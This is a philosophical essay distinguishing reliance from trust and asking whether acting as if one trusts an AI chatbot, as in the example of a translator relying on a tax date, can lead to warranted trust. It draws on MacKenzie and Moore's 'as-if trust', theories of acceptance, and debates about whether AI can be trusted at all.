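# Reliance without trust: whether acting as if we trust AI systems can build warranted trust

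## What trust adds to reliance

People regularly act on what an AI system tells them without trusting it. Suppose a self-employed translator says she does not trust chatbots. One evening, after the tax office's phone line has closed, she asks a chatbot for the last day to file her tax return. She copies the date into her calendar and plans the rest of her month around it, although she will pay a penalty if it is wrong. When a friend asks whether she has changed her mind about chatbots, she says she has not, and we need not suppose that she is lying or confused.

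Philosophers distinguish reliance from trust. To rely on someone or something is to act in a way that succeeds only if that person or thing performs as needed. Trust is reliance, or a readiness to rely, together with a further attitude towards the trusted party, such as confidence in its goodwill, commitment or competence. The translator denies trusting the chatbot, but she relies on it, because her plans for January work only if the date is right. She can do so without believing the date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that relying on an event requires only planning on it, or working around the supposition that it will happen, and a person can plan on something while doubting it.

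Most philosophers who write on trust treat it as reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley puts it, but they disagree about what that factor is.

### Baier's test

Trust is usually distinguished from reliance by what happens when the dependence goes wrong, an approach that goes back to the moral philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone who trusts risks being "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed their trust. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, from the University of St Andrews, gives the later and plainer examples of a late bus and a chair that gives way under its occupant. Neither betrays anyone, whereas a family that abandons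 one of its members does.

The short form claims too much, because plenty of broken trust falls short of betrayal. The paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the later literature ignores Baier's words "or at least let down". A man promises not to spend a gift of money on drugs, and then does. A defender leaves the near post open while his goalkeeper covers the rest of the goal. A stranger gives the wrong time to someone who asks for it. Each has let another person down, but "betrayal" is too strong a word. The paper reserves that word for relationships that depend on loyalty. An author who misses a journal's deadline annoys the editor, but one who finishes the article and sends it to a rival journal may well have betrayed him.

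The correction matters for the translator because the closest human parallel to her chatbot is the stranger who gives the wrong time. Her dealings with the chatbot involve no loyalty, so her not feeling betrayed by a wrong date would be little evidence that she doesn't trust it. Her reaction would suggest trust if she felt let down, as she might by the stranger, rather than merely inconvenienced, as she would by a stopped clock. People's reactions to chatbots may not fit neatly into either category. The test also doesn't explain why a failure should wrong the person in one kind of dependence and only inconvenience her in the other.

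### What the extra factor might be

Baier held that trust adds reliance on the other person's goodwill. A shopper may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but she trusts him when she also counts on him to want his customers unharmed. In 1996, Karen Jones added the condition that the person who trusts expects the other to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. One lasting objection is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Another is that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. Jones later abandoned the theory, concluding that goodwill covers too little if it means friendly feeling and explains nothing if it means any positive motive.

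The political theorist Russell Hardin bases trust on the trusted person's self-interest. On this view, one person trusts another when she thinks that he values their continuing relationship and therefore has reasons of his own to take her interests into account. In a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust, he writes, "You encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The account suits people who know little about each other except what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him to fantasise about. He meets Hardin's condition, and the women can rely on him to treat them well, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

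Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. For her, to trust someone to do something is to believe that the person has a commitment to doing it and to rely on them to meet that commitment, for whatever reason. In her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who lives off the leftovers relies on the colleague but has no reason to feel betrayed on a day when there are none. If the two had planned to share lunch that day, the colleague would owe an apology. A difficulty for this account is that someone can also trust people to break a commitment. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor in the water after a sinking who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and who felt betrayed when they followed it.

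Other philosophers explain trust by what the truster thinks she is entitled to. Margaret Urban Walker distinguishes expecting that someone will do something, which is a prediction, from expecting it of him, which is a demand. On this view, trust involves the demand. In some versions, including Jones's later one, the truster also expects the other person to treat her dependence on him as a reason to do it. Hawley complained that these writers seldom say when people are entitled to make such a demand, and she appealed to commitments to try to explain when they are.

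These disputes are nearly all about motive and obligation, because hardly anyone denies that trust involves a belief in the other's competence. Baier, in her later lectures *Trust*, listed competence beside goodwill among the things a trusting person believes. With a chatbot, competence is more in question than motive. The translator doubts that it has the date right but isn't worried that it bears her ill will.

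For a doubt of that sort a thinner notion of trust may be enough. Paul Faulkner separates "affective" trust, which carries the demand just described, from "predictive" trust, which is reliance together with the belief that the other party will come through. When predictive trust fails, only disappointment is in order, and critics such as Jones complain that theories of this type lose the difference between trust and mere reliance. The complaint is fair as far as betrayal goes. But predictive trust still contains something that the translator lacks, namely the belief. She has planned on the date without being confident of it. So there is a gap between her reliance and trust even on the least demanding account, and it would remain whether or not a machine can have goodwill or commitments. (Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial",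 which leaves the status of AI systems open.)

### Reliance without trust, trust without reliance

"We can still rely where we no longer trust", Baier wrote of customers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has deliberately poisoned food on its shelves. They buy with suspicion and anxiety because they have to eat. Joshua Kelsall's *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) describes a couple, Sam and Susan, who want to stay together after Susan has cheated. Sam doubts her but refrains from checking up on her. Kelsall supports his reading of the case with psychological studies of couples after infidelity. People who stayed often gave reasons unrelated to trust, such as keeping a family together, and some still felt the urge to monitor their partner long afterwards. These self-reports cannot settle what the word "trust" means, but they do show that people in such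 situations distinguish trust from reliance on their own.

In these cases, people rely on another party out of necessity, to save a marriage or for lack of a better option. None of these reasons is evidence that the other party will perform. The translator's reason, a closed telephone line, is not evidence of this either.

Whether there can be trust without reliance is more contested. Kelsall argues that there can. In one of his cases, Sarah needs someone to look after her cat. Tom and Anna are equally fond of cats and, as far as she can tell, equally dependable, but she asks Tom because he lives on her street. If trust were a kind of reliance, she would trust Tom and not Anna, which seems wrong because Anna's character had no bearing on the choice. In another case, a regulator must apply the same inspections to three organisations, one of which has a bad record. It can have full confidence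 in the other two and still inspect them as strictly as the third. Kelsall concludes that to trust someone is to believe that they would keep a commitment if one relied on them to keep it.

There are two standard objections to the view that trust is a belief. The first is that a mere belief exposes nobody to betrayal. The second is that parents who lend the car to an unreliable teenager, hoping that he will grow into the responsibility, seem to trust him without believing that he will take care of it. Kelsall answers that relying on someone exposes a person to betrayal, and that the parents rely on their son as a trusting parent would without yet trusting him. In his cat-sitter case, Sarah trusts Anna with the cat but doesn't rely on her, because Tom is home. This is a convincing case against the view that trust requires reliance on the present occasion, but it shows less than he supposes.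 Trust may still require a readiness to rely, since Sarah would have handed Anna the keys if Tom had been away.

### Attitude, act and trustworthiness

Part of this disagreement comes from the verb "trust". Saying that a climber trusts her partner usually describes an attitude, which she keeps even while asleep. Saying that she is trusting him to hold her describes an act. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses the climber to show that the act can occur without the attitude. With nothing else to hold on to, she grabs the hand of a partner whose grip she does not trust. Soldiers who surrender while fairly sure that the enemy will shoot are in the same position. Kelsall would not call the climber's act trust, and the paper would, but on both accounts a person can perform the act without the attitude. The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Alfred Moore call doing this knowingly "as-if trust".

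Trust is an attitude of the person who depends on another party, and trustworthiness is a property of that party. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. Either can also change without the other, so a rise in the number of people who trust chatbots would not by itself show that chatbots had become more trustworthy.

Trust and reliance both usually attach to a task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. Philosophers describe this as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X, and most regard it as more basic than trusting somebody in general. With people, it is often easy to judge what to trust them to do. Almost anyone can see that watering plants and minding a child require different abilities, and can make a fair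 guess at which of them the neighbour has.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make it harder. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, computing at each step which continuation is likely given its training and the text so far. The same process produces right and wrong answers, so the wrong ones are as grammatical as the right ones and often sound as sure. A stranger who is unsure of the time may hesitate or squint at his watch, while a wrong date from a chatbot can look exactly like a correct one. Accuracy also varies sharply between tasks that look alike to the user. The ordinary filing date appears on thousands of web pages, and a model will very probably reproduce it. The question is hardly longer for someone who moved abroad halfway through the year, but the answer may be wrong. A chatbot that searches the web first will avoid some of these errors, though it can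 still find the wrong page or last year's. The translator therefore has little evidence for deciding whether X is tax dates in general or only the common ones.

Suppose her date was correct, and she asks the system again the next year and the year after. By then she will have relied on it repeatedly and may trust it, though she never set out to. Her trust could rest on good reasons to expect the system to perform, or only on habit and the absence of a penalty so far. Can reliance that begins without trust lead to warranted trust?

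## Acting as if one trusts

MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, raise the same question about dealings between people. Their main example is Albert, who has a leaking roof. He searches online in a hurry and finds a few roofers who take emergency jobs, all with mixed reviews. One firm offers a temporary repair now and the full job in two weeks if he pays part of the price, thousands of pounds, in advance. Albert has little reason to trust the firm and no particular reason to distrust it. He pays and hopes that the roofers will come back.

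Albert has done what a trusting customer would do, so an onlooker could not tell that he is only acting as if he trusts the roofers. MacKenzie and Moore define as-if trust as acting in trusting ways without sufficient warrant for trust, where warrant means good reasons to trust that the person finds plausible. The definition covers people who lack such reasons, are unsure whether they have them, or have good reasons for distrust. It doesn't specify how much warrant is sufficient, and it is compatible with several theories of trust. For example, if trust requires a commitment, Albert can doubt that the roofers feel committed and still act as though they do.

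### Surplus risk

Everyone who trusts takes a risk, but Albert takes a larger one. MacKenzie and Moore use the term "surplus risk" for the risk that a person bears beyond what he would bear if trust were warranted. They give no figures, so these are invented. Suppose that trust in a roofer would be warranted at a 2% chance of failure, that Albert puts this firm's chance of failure at 15%, and that he stands to lose £4,000. His expected loss would be 0.02 × £4,000 = £80 with a roofer who warranted trust, but it is 0.15 × £4,000 = £600 with this firm, so his surplus expected loss is £520.

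That figure is also the most Albert should pay to keep looking for a roofer he could trust. He should continue if two more weeks of searching would cost him £300 in ruined plaster, but hire the firm he has found if they would cost him £1,000. This calculation assumes that he minds losses in proportion to their size, which people often don't. Someone whose entire savings were £4,000 would pay more than £520 to avoid the gamble, and MacKenzie and Moore note that the burden of surplus risk depends on a person's resources.

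The 15% is Albert's estimate, and the firm may be better or worse than he thinks. So the surplus could disappear because the roofers become more reliable, or because Albert discovers that they were reliable all along. It could also seem to disappear because he has grown used to them and stopped noticing that he is as exposed as before.

### Why people feign trust

Albert acts as he does because he lacks options. Pedestrians and cyclists are in the same position when they share a road with drivers who may be looking at their phones. The political theorist Mark Warren presented such situations as a choice between trust and withdrawal, since a person who won't trust strangers not to mug him can't leave the house. MacKenzie and Moore answer that he can distrust strangers and go out anyway, because staying at home would be worse for him than the surplus risk. His motive is self-interest, though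 he may not feel that he has chosen freely. People with little money or power have the fewest alternatives, and MacKenzie and Moore expect them to resent their dependence even when it turns out well.

In another example, Miguel has both options and good information. His brother, who has a history of not repaying loans, asks to borrow a fair sum. Miguel doubts he will be repaid, but he makes the loan because refusing might ruin their relationship, which he values more than the money. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls this altruistic trust: trusting someone more than the evidence warrants, as a gift to that person and to the community. It can show respect and preserve a relationship, and so set an example to others. MacKenzie and Moore call it as-if trust, because Miguel doesn't believe his brother will repay him. They concede that "pretending" may not fully describe what Mansbridge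 has in mind, which includes a long effort to become someone who gives others the benefit of the doubt.

People may also feign trust to bring about good conduct, as the philosophers Philip Pettit and Philip Nickel describe in different ways. People often have several of these motives at once. Miguel, for example, acts partly for his own sake, partly for his brother's and partly to avoid an awkward conversation.

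MacKenzie and Moore expect as-if trust to be especially common in politics, where opposed interests make trust unwise and open distrust is damaging. Nelson Mandela and F. W. de Klerk negotiated the end of apartheid with little personal trust between them. Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat took a similar risk in 1993, but their attempt failed. The South African case shows that people can get some of the benefits of trust without trusting each other, though we can't judge from a few well-known negotiations how often this works.

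Albert relies on the roofers because his payment achieves its purpose only if they come back. Miguel does what a trusting brother would do, but he doesn't rely on repayment. His loan can achieve its purpose of keeping him close to his brother even if his brother never repays a penny. This difference matters for AI because the translator, like Albert, relies on the other party.

### Can a person decide to trust?

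Some philosophers would describe cases like these as trust. In Richard Holton's example, a shopkeeper learns that her new employee has just been convicted of petty theft, and she must decide whether to leave him in charge of the till. She may think trusting him is the best way to draw him back into the moral community. On Holton's view, she can decide to trust him without believing he is trustworthy, as long as she doesn't positively believe he will steal.

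Russell Hardin disagreed. He held that trust is a belief that depends on evidence, like a belief about the weather, so the shopkeeper can choose only how to act. MacKenzie and Moore agree with Hardin about the belief but go further than Holton about the act. They think the shopkeeper could hand over the till even while expecting a theft, though at a higher surplus risk. They also reject Hardin's sharp boundary between trust and action, because acting as if one trusts may provide reasons for trusting later.

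Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, defends Holton. If the shopkeeper lets her suspicion show as she hands over the till, the employee might admit that she has grounds for it and still resent it. Faulkner infers that she must have been free to take a trusting attitude instead. The inference is not conclusive, since the employee may resent only that she let the suspicion show, which she could have avoided by pretending better. In any case, the trust Faulkner thinks she can choose is the affective kind, in which she expects the employee to treat her dependence on him as a reason to be honest. Faulkner agrees that she can't simply decide to believe the till will be safe.

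In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) explains why practical reasons cannot supply that belief. She uses another of Holton's examples, a drama-class exercise in which a student closes her eyes and falls backwards for her classmates to catch her. Just before falling, the student may conclude that they will catch her. Any remaining fear is then irrational, like fear of the dark, and she tries to talk herself out of it. Or she may still doubt them but fall anyway, because refusing would hurt their feelings. Her fear is then reasonable, and she can only decide that the risk is worth taking. Her classmates' feelings are a reason to fall, but they have no bearing on whether the classmates will catch her. Hieronymi calls this second case "entrusting" and reserves "full-fledged" trust for the case that includes the belief.

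The difference between trusting someone and acting as if one does is clearest when one person takes another's word for something. A woman accused of a serious mistake tells her friends that she didn't make it, and she wants them to believe her. Friends who doubt her can still defend her in public and give her responsible work, but doing so isn't the same as believing her. The value of the friendship isn't evidence that she is telling the truth.

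In *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, Ullmann-Margalit (2001) considers what people should do when they have no sufficient reason either to trust or to distrust. As MacKenzie and Moore summarise her position, she recommends a general presumption in favour of behaving as if one trusts, on grounds of rational self-interest. They reply that no general rule fits all cases, that self-interest is only one motive among several, and that people also feign trust when they actively distrust someone. Their first point is especially strong for chatbots, whose accuracy varies so much between similar questions.

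### Acceptance

The translator doesn't believe the date, but she isn't idly imagining it either. Frost-Arnold (2014), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, would say that she accepts it, which means using it as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not she believes it. Frost-Arnold takes the notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who imagines three people deciding whether to build a house together. To keep their discussion simple, they agree to assume that every subcontractor will charge the top of his estimated range. None of them needs to believe this, and none would use that figure to bet on the final cost, but they use it to decide whether to build.

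On Bratman's account, a reasonable belief stays the same from one setting to another. It depends mainly on evidence, is not normally under direct voluntary control, and has to fit with the person's other beliefs. By contrast, people can choose to accept a claim for convenience in one setting and not in the next. Acceptance is also more than supposing something for the sake of argument, because someone who accepts a claim thinks she has a reason to act on it. A cat owner can suppose that she has become severely allergic and work out what she would do, but this gives her no reason to call the animal shelter.

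Frost-Arnold uses acceptance to show how people can have practical reasons for what she calls trust. The case closest to everyday AI use is a patient facing a minor medical procedure who hardly knows her doctor and has read that local oversight is lax. Investigating would take time and make her anxious, so she plans her recovery on the assumption that the doctor is competent. Frost-Arnold calls this "coping trust" because its purpose is to simplify the patient's planning. In another case, a listener suspects that prejudice is making him discount what a woman tells him, so he decides to reason from her claims as if they were reliable.

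Hieronymi would deny that the patient fully trusts her doctor. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Frost-Arnold says she uses "trust" in the loose everyday sense that includes reliance. If trust is distinguished from reliance, acceptance describes reliance without belief well. It also explains why a person may rely on a source for one purpose and refuse to for another. In Frost-Arnold's example, someone tells a friend a secret when exposure would do little harm but not when it would damage her reputation. The translator might use the chatbot's date for her own calendar but decline to pass it on to a client.

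Frost-Arnold argues that nobody can reasonably accept a claim when the evidence against it is overwhelming. For example, a person can hand her savings to a known swindler, but she can't sensibly plan her retirement around getting them back. As-if trust is therefore broader than acceptance, because people can act as if they trust someone even when they expect that person to fail them.

Preparing for failure also weakens acceptance. A teacher who has invited a guest speaker may write an introduction for her but also bring a film in case she forgets to come. Frost-Arnold thinks a little of this preparation shows a mixture of trust and distrust, while a lot shows a lack of trust. If the translator set money aside for a penalty, she would still be relying on the date, but with less risk.

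### Does the distinction make a difference?

MacKenzie and Moore consider the objection that "as-if trust" may simply be trust. Albert and a trusting customer pay the same money to the same firm, and trust always involves a leap of faith because nobody is ever certain about other people. Their basic reply is that Albert is conscious of a gap between what he does and what he thinks. They therefore argue, against the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that people may be telling the truth when they tell pollsters that they distrust companies they buy from. They also argue that the gap affects how people check on one another and how they respond to failure.

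MacKenzie and Moore conclude that trust precludes monitoring but as-if trust permits it. On their account, a shopper who trusts the cashier doesn't count her change, while one who only acts as if she trusts him will want to count it, and may wait until she has left the shop so that he doesn't notice. People can also check openly. Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust but verify" to the Soviet side, making clear that he would cooperate while keeping watch.

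This conclusion is too strong, since Kelsall's regulator inspects even the organisations in which it has full confidence. But people who trust still have no doubt of their own prompting them to check, though they may do so out of duty or routine. Albert's doubt gives him a reason to photograph the temporary repair, keep the receipt and ring the firm after a week. If these steps make the roofers more likely to return, or help him recover his money, they reduce his surplus risk below £520.

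The reply about failure is weaker. MacKenzie and Moore think that failed as-if trust calls for responses other than a sense of betrayal, and that the response depends on why the person was pretending to trust. Albert may resent the circumstances that left him so few options, while parents who lent a teenager the car hoping it would improve him will more likely feel disappointed.

A comparison by Hieronymi gives MacKenzie and Moore some support. Suppose a friend gives away a secret in two cases, for the same reasons and with the same results. In the first, the person who confided in him was sure he would keep it. In the second, she had doubts but told him anyway to build up the friendship. Hieronymi thinks the second betrayal is smaller, because there was less trust to betray. MacKenzie and Moore go further and say that failures of as-if trust are not betrayals, since the other party has not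 taken on the obligations of trust. Albert's roofers, however, took his money and promised to return. If they vanish, they have broken an obligation to him, whatever he privately thought of their reviews.

Feeling betrayed by a chatbot may be out of place whether or not the user trusted it. Users who trust it and users who only act as if they do still differ in how far they have allowed for error. MacKenzie and Moore suggest that people may tolerate disappointments in as-if trust more readily than betrayals, because they saw the risk. They also suggest that as-if trust may respond faster to bad news than unreflective trust, which they compare to the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and keeps going because he hasn't noticed the ground is gone. They offer no data for either conjecture, but the two are compatible. A user who expects some wrong answers has no reason to give up after one, but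 has good reason to reconsider if they come more often than she expected.

### Applying the account to AI systems

MacKenzie and Moore discuss relations between people, and their language of pretence doesn't fit chatbots well. People ordinarily feign trust to influence what someone else thinks or feels. The shopper doesn't want the cashier to notice her doubts, and Miguel wants his brother to feel respected. Faulkner discusses a similar case from Montaigne, who left a servant in sole charge of his purse and thought this would oblige the man to be honest. Faulkner argues that the obligation would vanish if the servant saw that Montaigne was trusting him merely to make him behave. The translator who copies down the chatbot's date has nobody to convince and doesn't expect the chatbot to feel respected.

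Some reasons for acting as if one trusts require an audience, so they don't apply to a user who regards an AI system as a tool. She has no reason to show it respect or spare its feelings, and she can't expect it to behave better to protect its reputation, although reliance might improve it in other ways. Other reasons don't require an audience. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing, for example, isn't trying to deceive the driver. The user may likewise have reason to rely on the system because she has few other options, or because relying on it seems likely to do less harm than not relying on it.

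Acting on an AI system's outputs without holding that the system deserves trust can be called "as-if reliance". The user does rely on the system, so "as if" refers only to the missing trust. This is close to acceptance without pretence. Frost-Arnold objects to equating trust with acting as if one trusts, partly because pretence takes effort. A patient who only pretended to trust her doctor would have to keep up appearances, and could go on worrying about both the procedure and the pretence, whereas a chatbot user has no appearances to keep up.

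The translator even has an advantage over the shopper. Checking on people can offend them, which is why the shopper counts her change outside. The translator can ring the tax office the next morning without offending anyone, though checking still takes time.

A sceptic might object that trust in an AI system does not exist, so a user's behaviour cannot resemble it. Ullmann-Margalit held a similar view about institutions such as courts and the police. She thought it was a misnomer to speak of trusting them, though not of distrusting them. The objection has force if trust requires goodwill or a commitment, but predictive trust requires neither.

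Habitual use is a harder problem, because MacKenzie and Moore assume that nobody can pretend unreflectively and that as-if trust therefore always involves a conscious decision. Albert, for example, reads the reviews and then decides. Much AI use involves no such decision. Someone types a question into a search engine, reads the AI-generated summary above the links and acts on it while thinking about something else. If a friend later asks whether she trusts these summaries, she may sincerely say no, but she didn't set aside any doubt when she acted, because none occurred to her.

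As-if reliance can therefore be deliberate or unreflective. A deliberate user recognises that she lacks good reasons to trust the system, but acts on its output because she judges the risk worth taking. An unreflective user acts on it without considering whether the system deserves trust. Only the deliberate form matches MacKenzie and Moore's concept. Both forms can carry the same surplus risk, but the deliberate user can manage it by considering how much harm a mistake would do and relying on the system only where the harm would be small. The unreflective user may act just as quickly when £5,000 is at stake as when £5 is.

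Unreflective as-if reliance is hard to tell apart from trust. On theories of intuitive trust, which MacKenzie and Moore set aside, people take others' reliability for granted until they have a reason not to. Taking a system's reliability for granted can closely resemble never having thought about it. A rough test is what the user does when more depends on the answer. If she begins to check, she probably had no settled confidence in the system, but she probably did if the suggestion that she should check surprises her. The test will misclassify some people, since careful users check even what they trust. The same person can also drift from one state to another. The translator thought about the risk in her first year, but by the third, with her calendar looking the same, she may copy the date without thinking about it.

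### Two routes to warranted trust

MacKenzie and Moore leave open whether as-if trust can create warranted trust over time. They point out that people who act as if they trust often aren't trying to build trust. Albert, for example, wants a dry house and hopes not to need a roofer again for a very long time. But they suggest that acting as if one trusts may eventually affect one's beliefs, and so turn distrust into trust.

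Holton thought that someone who decides to trust a friend's word can come to believe it as a result. Hieronymi objects that such a belief is unstable, because once the person recognises that it came from a decision unconnected with its truth, she can see that she has no support for it, and if she is rational she will lose it. The objection also applies to a user whose confidence in a chatbot has grown out of habit. That confidence is warranted only if the user has good reasons to expect the system to perform.

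Reliance could lead to such reasons either by improving the party one relies on or by letting one learn how reliable it already is. These correspond to the two ways in which Albert's surplus risk could really disappear.

Albert's roofers might take more care because he is counting on them, reducing their chance of failure from 15% to 2%. Reliance can improve an AI system only if people's use of it affects the system or its developer, and the resulting changes make its answers more accurate rather than just more pleasing. Such improvement makes the system more trustworthy, but a user still needs evidence of it, from her own experience or from someone who has tested the system, before she has a reason to trust it.

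Learning requires no change in the system. Suppose the roofers' chance of failure was 2% from the start, and Albert discovers this over many jobs. He could just as well discover that it was 30% and take his business elsewhere. A user can learn in this way from relying on an AI system only if four conditions hold.

Errors must come to light. Albert will find out about a bad repair the next time it rains. The translator will hear from the tax office if she files late, but she may never learn of a deduction the chatbot failed to mention, and would then count a poor answer as a good one.

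Her trust must also rise when answers prove right and fall when they prove wrong, by roughly as much as the results justify. If it rises because the answers are well written or the system has become familiar, she is not learning from experience how reliable the system is.

The past record must be relevant to the next use. Several correct answers about ordinary filing dates are weak evidence that the system will be right about the year she moves abroad. The developer may also have replaced the model since she last asked.

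Finally, the translator must keep checking the chatbot's answers against an outside source. If she stops, she will learn only of errors that cause visible trouble, and her trust will rest on an old record and a lack of complaints.

At best she will come to treat the chatbot's answers like the readings of a good thermometer. Hieronymi uses that comparison to describe reliance that falls short of trusting a friend, but such reliance is enough for predictive trust, which is all the translator lacked. Continued checking is harder to reconcile with MacKenzie and Moore's account, which holds that people who trust do not monitor. If that is right, a user who learns by checking that a system is reliable will tend to stop checking once she trusts it. Stopping may do little harm with a roofing firm that keeps the same crew for years, but a chatbot can change without its users noticing.

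## When trust in an AI system would be warranted

Philosophers mean at least three things when they call trust warranted. Trust is plausible when the conditions for trust exist between the two parties at all, well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy, and justified when the truster has good reasons for it, even if the other party turns out not to deserve it. MacKenzie and Moore define warrant as good reasons that the person finds plausible, which is closest to justification. A debate about plausibility has to come first, because some philosophers hold that nobody can trust an AI system, however good its record.

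### Whether people can trust an AI system at all

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI systems cannot be trusted. He collects five components from the main theories of trust. The truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. She may also feel betrayed by a failure, and she expects the other party to act from goodwill or from a commitment to their relationship. An AI system can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. Ryan thinks it fails the other two because it feels nothing, and so cannot be moved by someone's dependence on it, and because it is not a proper object of blame. People can still predict what it will do from its past performance, which Ryan calls reliance and some theorists call rational trust.

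Ryan supports this with a scenario from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines riding to hospital with his wife in a car driven by a robot chauffeur. The robot refuses to go through a red light and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that any trust in the robot was misplaced from the start.

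*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, separates the claim that we cannot trust AI from the claim that we should not. Ryan makes both claims. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision system causes a crash, he doesn't want the manufacturer to escape blame by pointing to the car's autonomy, and he thinks calling the car trustworthy makes it easier to do so. In another of his examples, users of an auction site rely on its algorithms but trust the company.

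The main objection is that Ryan takes theories designed for dealings between people and then finds that machines don't fit them. *Trust does not need to be human* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2020) made the same objection to a similar argument about medical AI. Ryan's answer is that a theory of trust that ignores motives leads to absurd results. In a variant of the employer case from the debate about Hardin, the man treats his female staff well only because he fears the law, yet on a purely predictive theory they can trust him. That is a good reason to keep prediction and trust apart for people, since an employer can have better or worse motives. A chatbot has no motives, so it is less clear what we lose by using "trust" to mean a belief that it will perform.

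The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. Ryan accepts that people can have what Faulkner calls predictive trust in an AI system, but he calls it reliance. He would still need to explain when a user's confidence in the system is deserved.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks which concept of trust would serve people best in practice. He suggests that either concept would do if everyone shared it and understood what they were doing. In practice they don't, and he thinks critics of trust in AI have overlooked that the narrow concept also limits people's ability to distrust machines. Someone warning a friend against a chatbot's tax advice, for example, would have to do so without saying they distrust the chatbot.

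Ordinary speakers don't seem to find it odd to talk of trusting an AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh goes further. According to *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (2026), he argues that we trust others when they appear trustworthy and are "good players in the social game", and that a chatbot can be one. He calls the resulting attitude virtual trust or quasi-trust. This may well describe how people respond to a fluent machine, but it doesn't establish when that response is warranted, because a good swindler also appears trustworthy.

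### Trust as not asking

Another reply to Ryan drops the requirement about motives without reducing trust to prediction. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one form of trust is relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. He usually walks on the ground without wondering whether it will hold him. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he still relies on the ground because he has nothing else to stand on, but he checks it before each step and so doesn't trust it. He can trust an online calendar in the same way, by going to the appointments it lists without questioning them. This attitude is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

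Nguyen's best evidence is the way people talk when things they rely on fail. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and survivors of earthquakes say they no longer trust the ground. He compares their sense of betrayal to what people feel when their own memory or hands fail. When a person stops questioning a thing, it becomes part of how she thinks and acts, so its failure feels like a failure of part of herself. He adds that people with limited minds have to stop questioning most of what they depend on, or they would never get anything done. He doesn't claim that this is the only form of trust, and he doesn't reject theories based on goodwill or commitment.

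If, by her third year, the translator has a settled disposition not to question the chatbot, Nguyen would say she trusts it, even if she tells her friends she doesn't. On that view, people who unreflectively act as if they trust an AI system would often be trusting it.

Viehoff raises two difficulties for Nguyen's account. First, it implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped thinking about whether he would appear, although Baier used them as a standard example of reliance without trust. Second, people sometimes seem to trust someone while still monitoring him, which the account would classify as mere reliance. The first difficulty is less serious than it looks, since Nguyen could accept that the neighbours trusted Kant's walk as they trusted a clock, though not Kant himself. The second is harder to answer, and Kelsall's regulator is another example of it.

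People can have good or bad reasons to stop questioning what they rely on, and whether their trust is warranted depends on those reasons. In Nguyen's example, climbers have to decide whether to trust an old rope. The manufacturer's good intentions don't help them decide, because the answer depends on what has happened to that rope. A climber who inspects it in the morning and then puts it out of mind has earned her unquestioning attitude, but only until the rope wears or frays. A climber who never looked at the rope may feel just as secure without having earned that attitude.

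### Reliability in place of trustworthiness

If the inspection matters most, perhaps AI developers should concentrate on making inspection possible and give up on trustworthiness, as Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*. They understand trust as expecting the other party to do the right thing for the right reasons. An AI system cannot recognise moral reasons, so they conclude that it cannot be trustworthy in this sense and that designing it to seem so would mislead its users. Users need it to be reliable and need to know how reliable it is.

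Dorsch and Deroy adapt their definition of reliability from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A system is reliable at a task if it tends to succeed and would also have succeeded in relevantly similar situations that did not arise, so a lucky run is not enough. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps American child-welfare workers decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts whether the agency will be involved with the family in the long term. The agency must investigate if the score is above a certain threshold. Otherwise a human screener decides, and may know things that the tool does not, such as that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other. In one study that Dorsch and Deroy discuss, screeners regarded the tool as unreliable because its score seemed to change at random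 when they ran it again on what looked like the same information.

A screener has to decide how much weight to give each score, and a machine's kindness, real or simulated, would not help her to do it. Dorsch and Deroy propose giving users reliability scores such as F1, and they cite recent experiments in which such scores improved calibration. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the system flags:

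F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Users would need to know both a tool's precision and its recall, because very different tools can have the same F1 score. A tool with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72, as does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. In child welfare, the first would miss four in ten real cases, while the second would lead to investigations of many families who have done nothing wrong.

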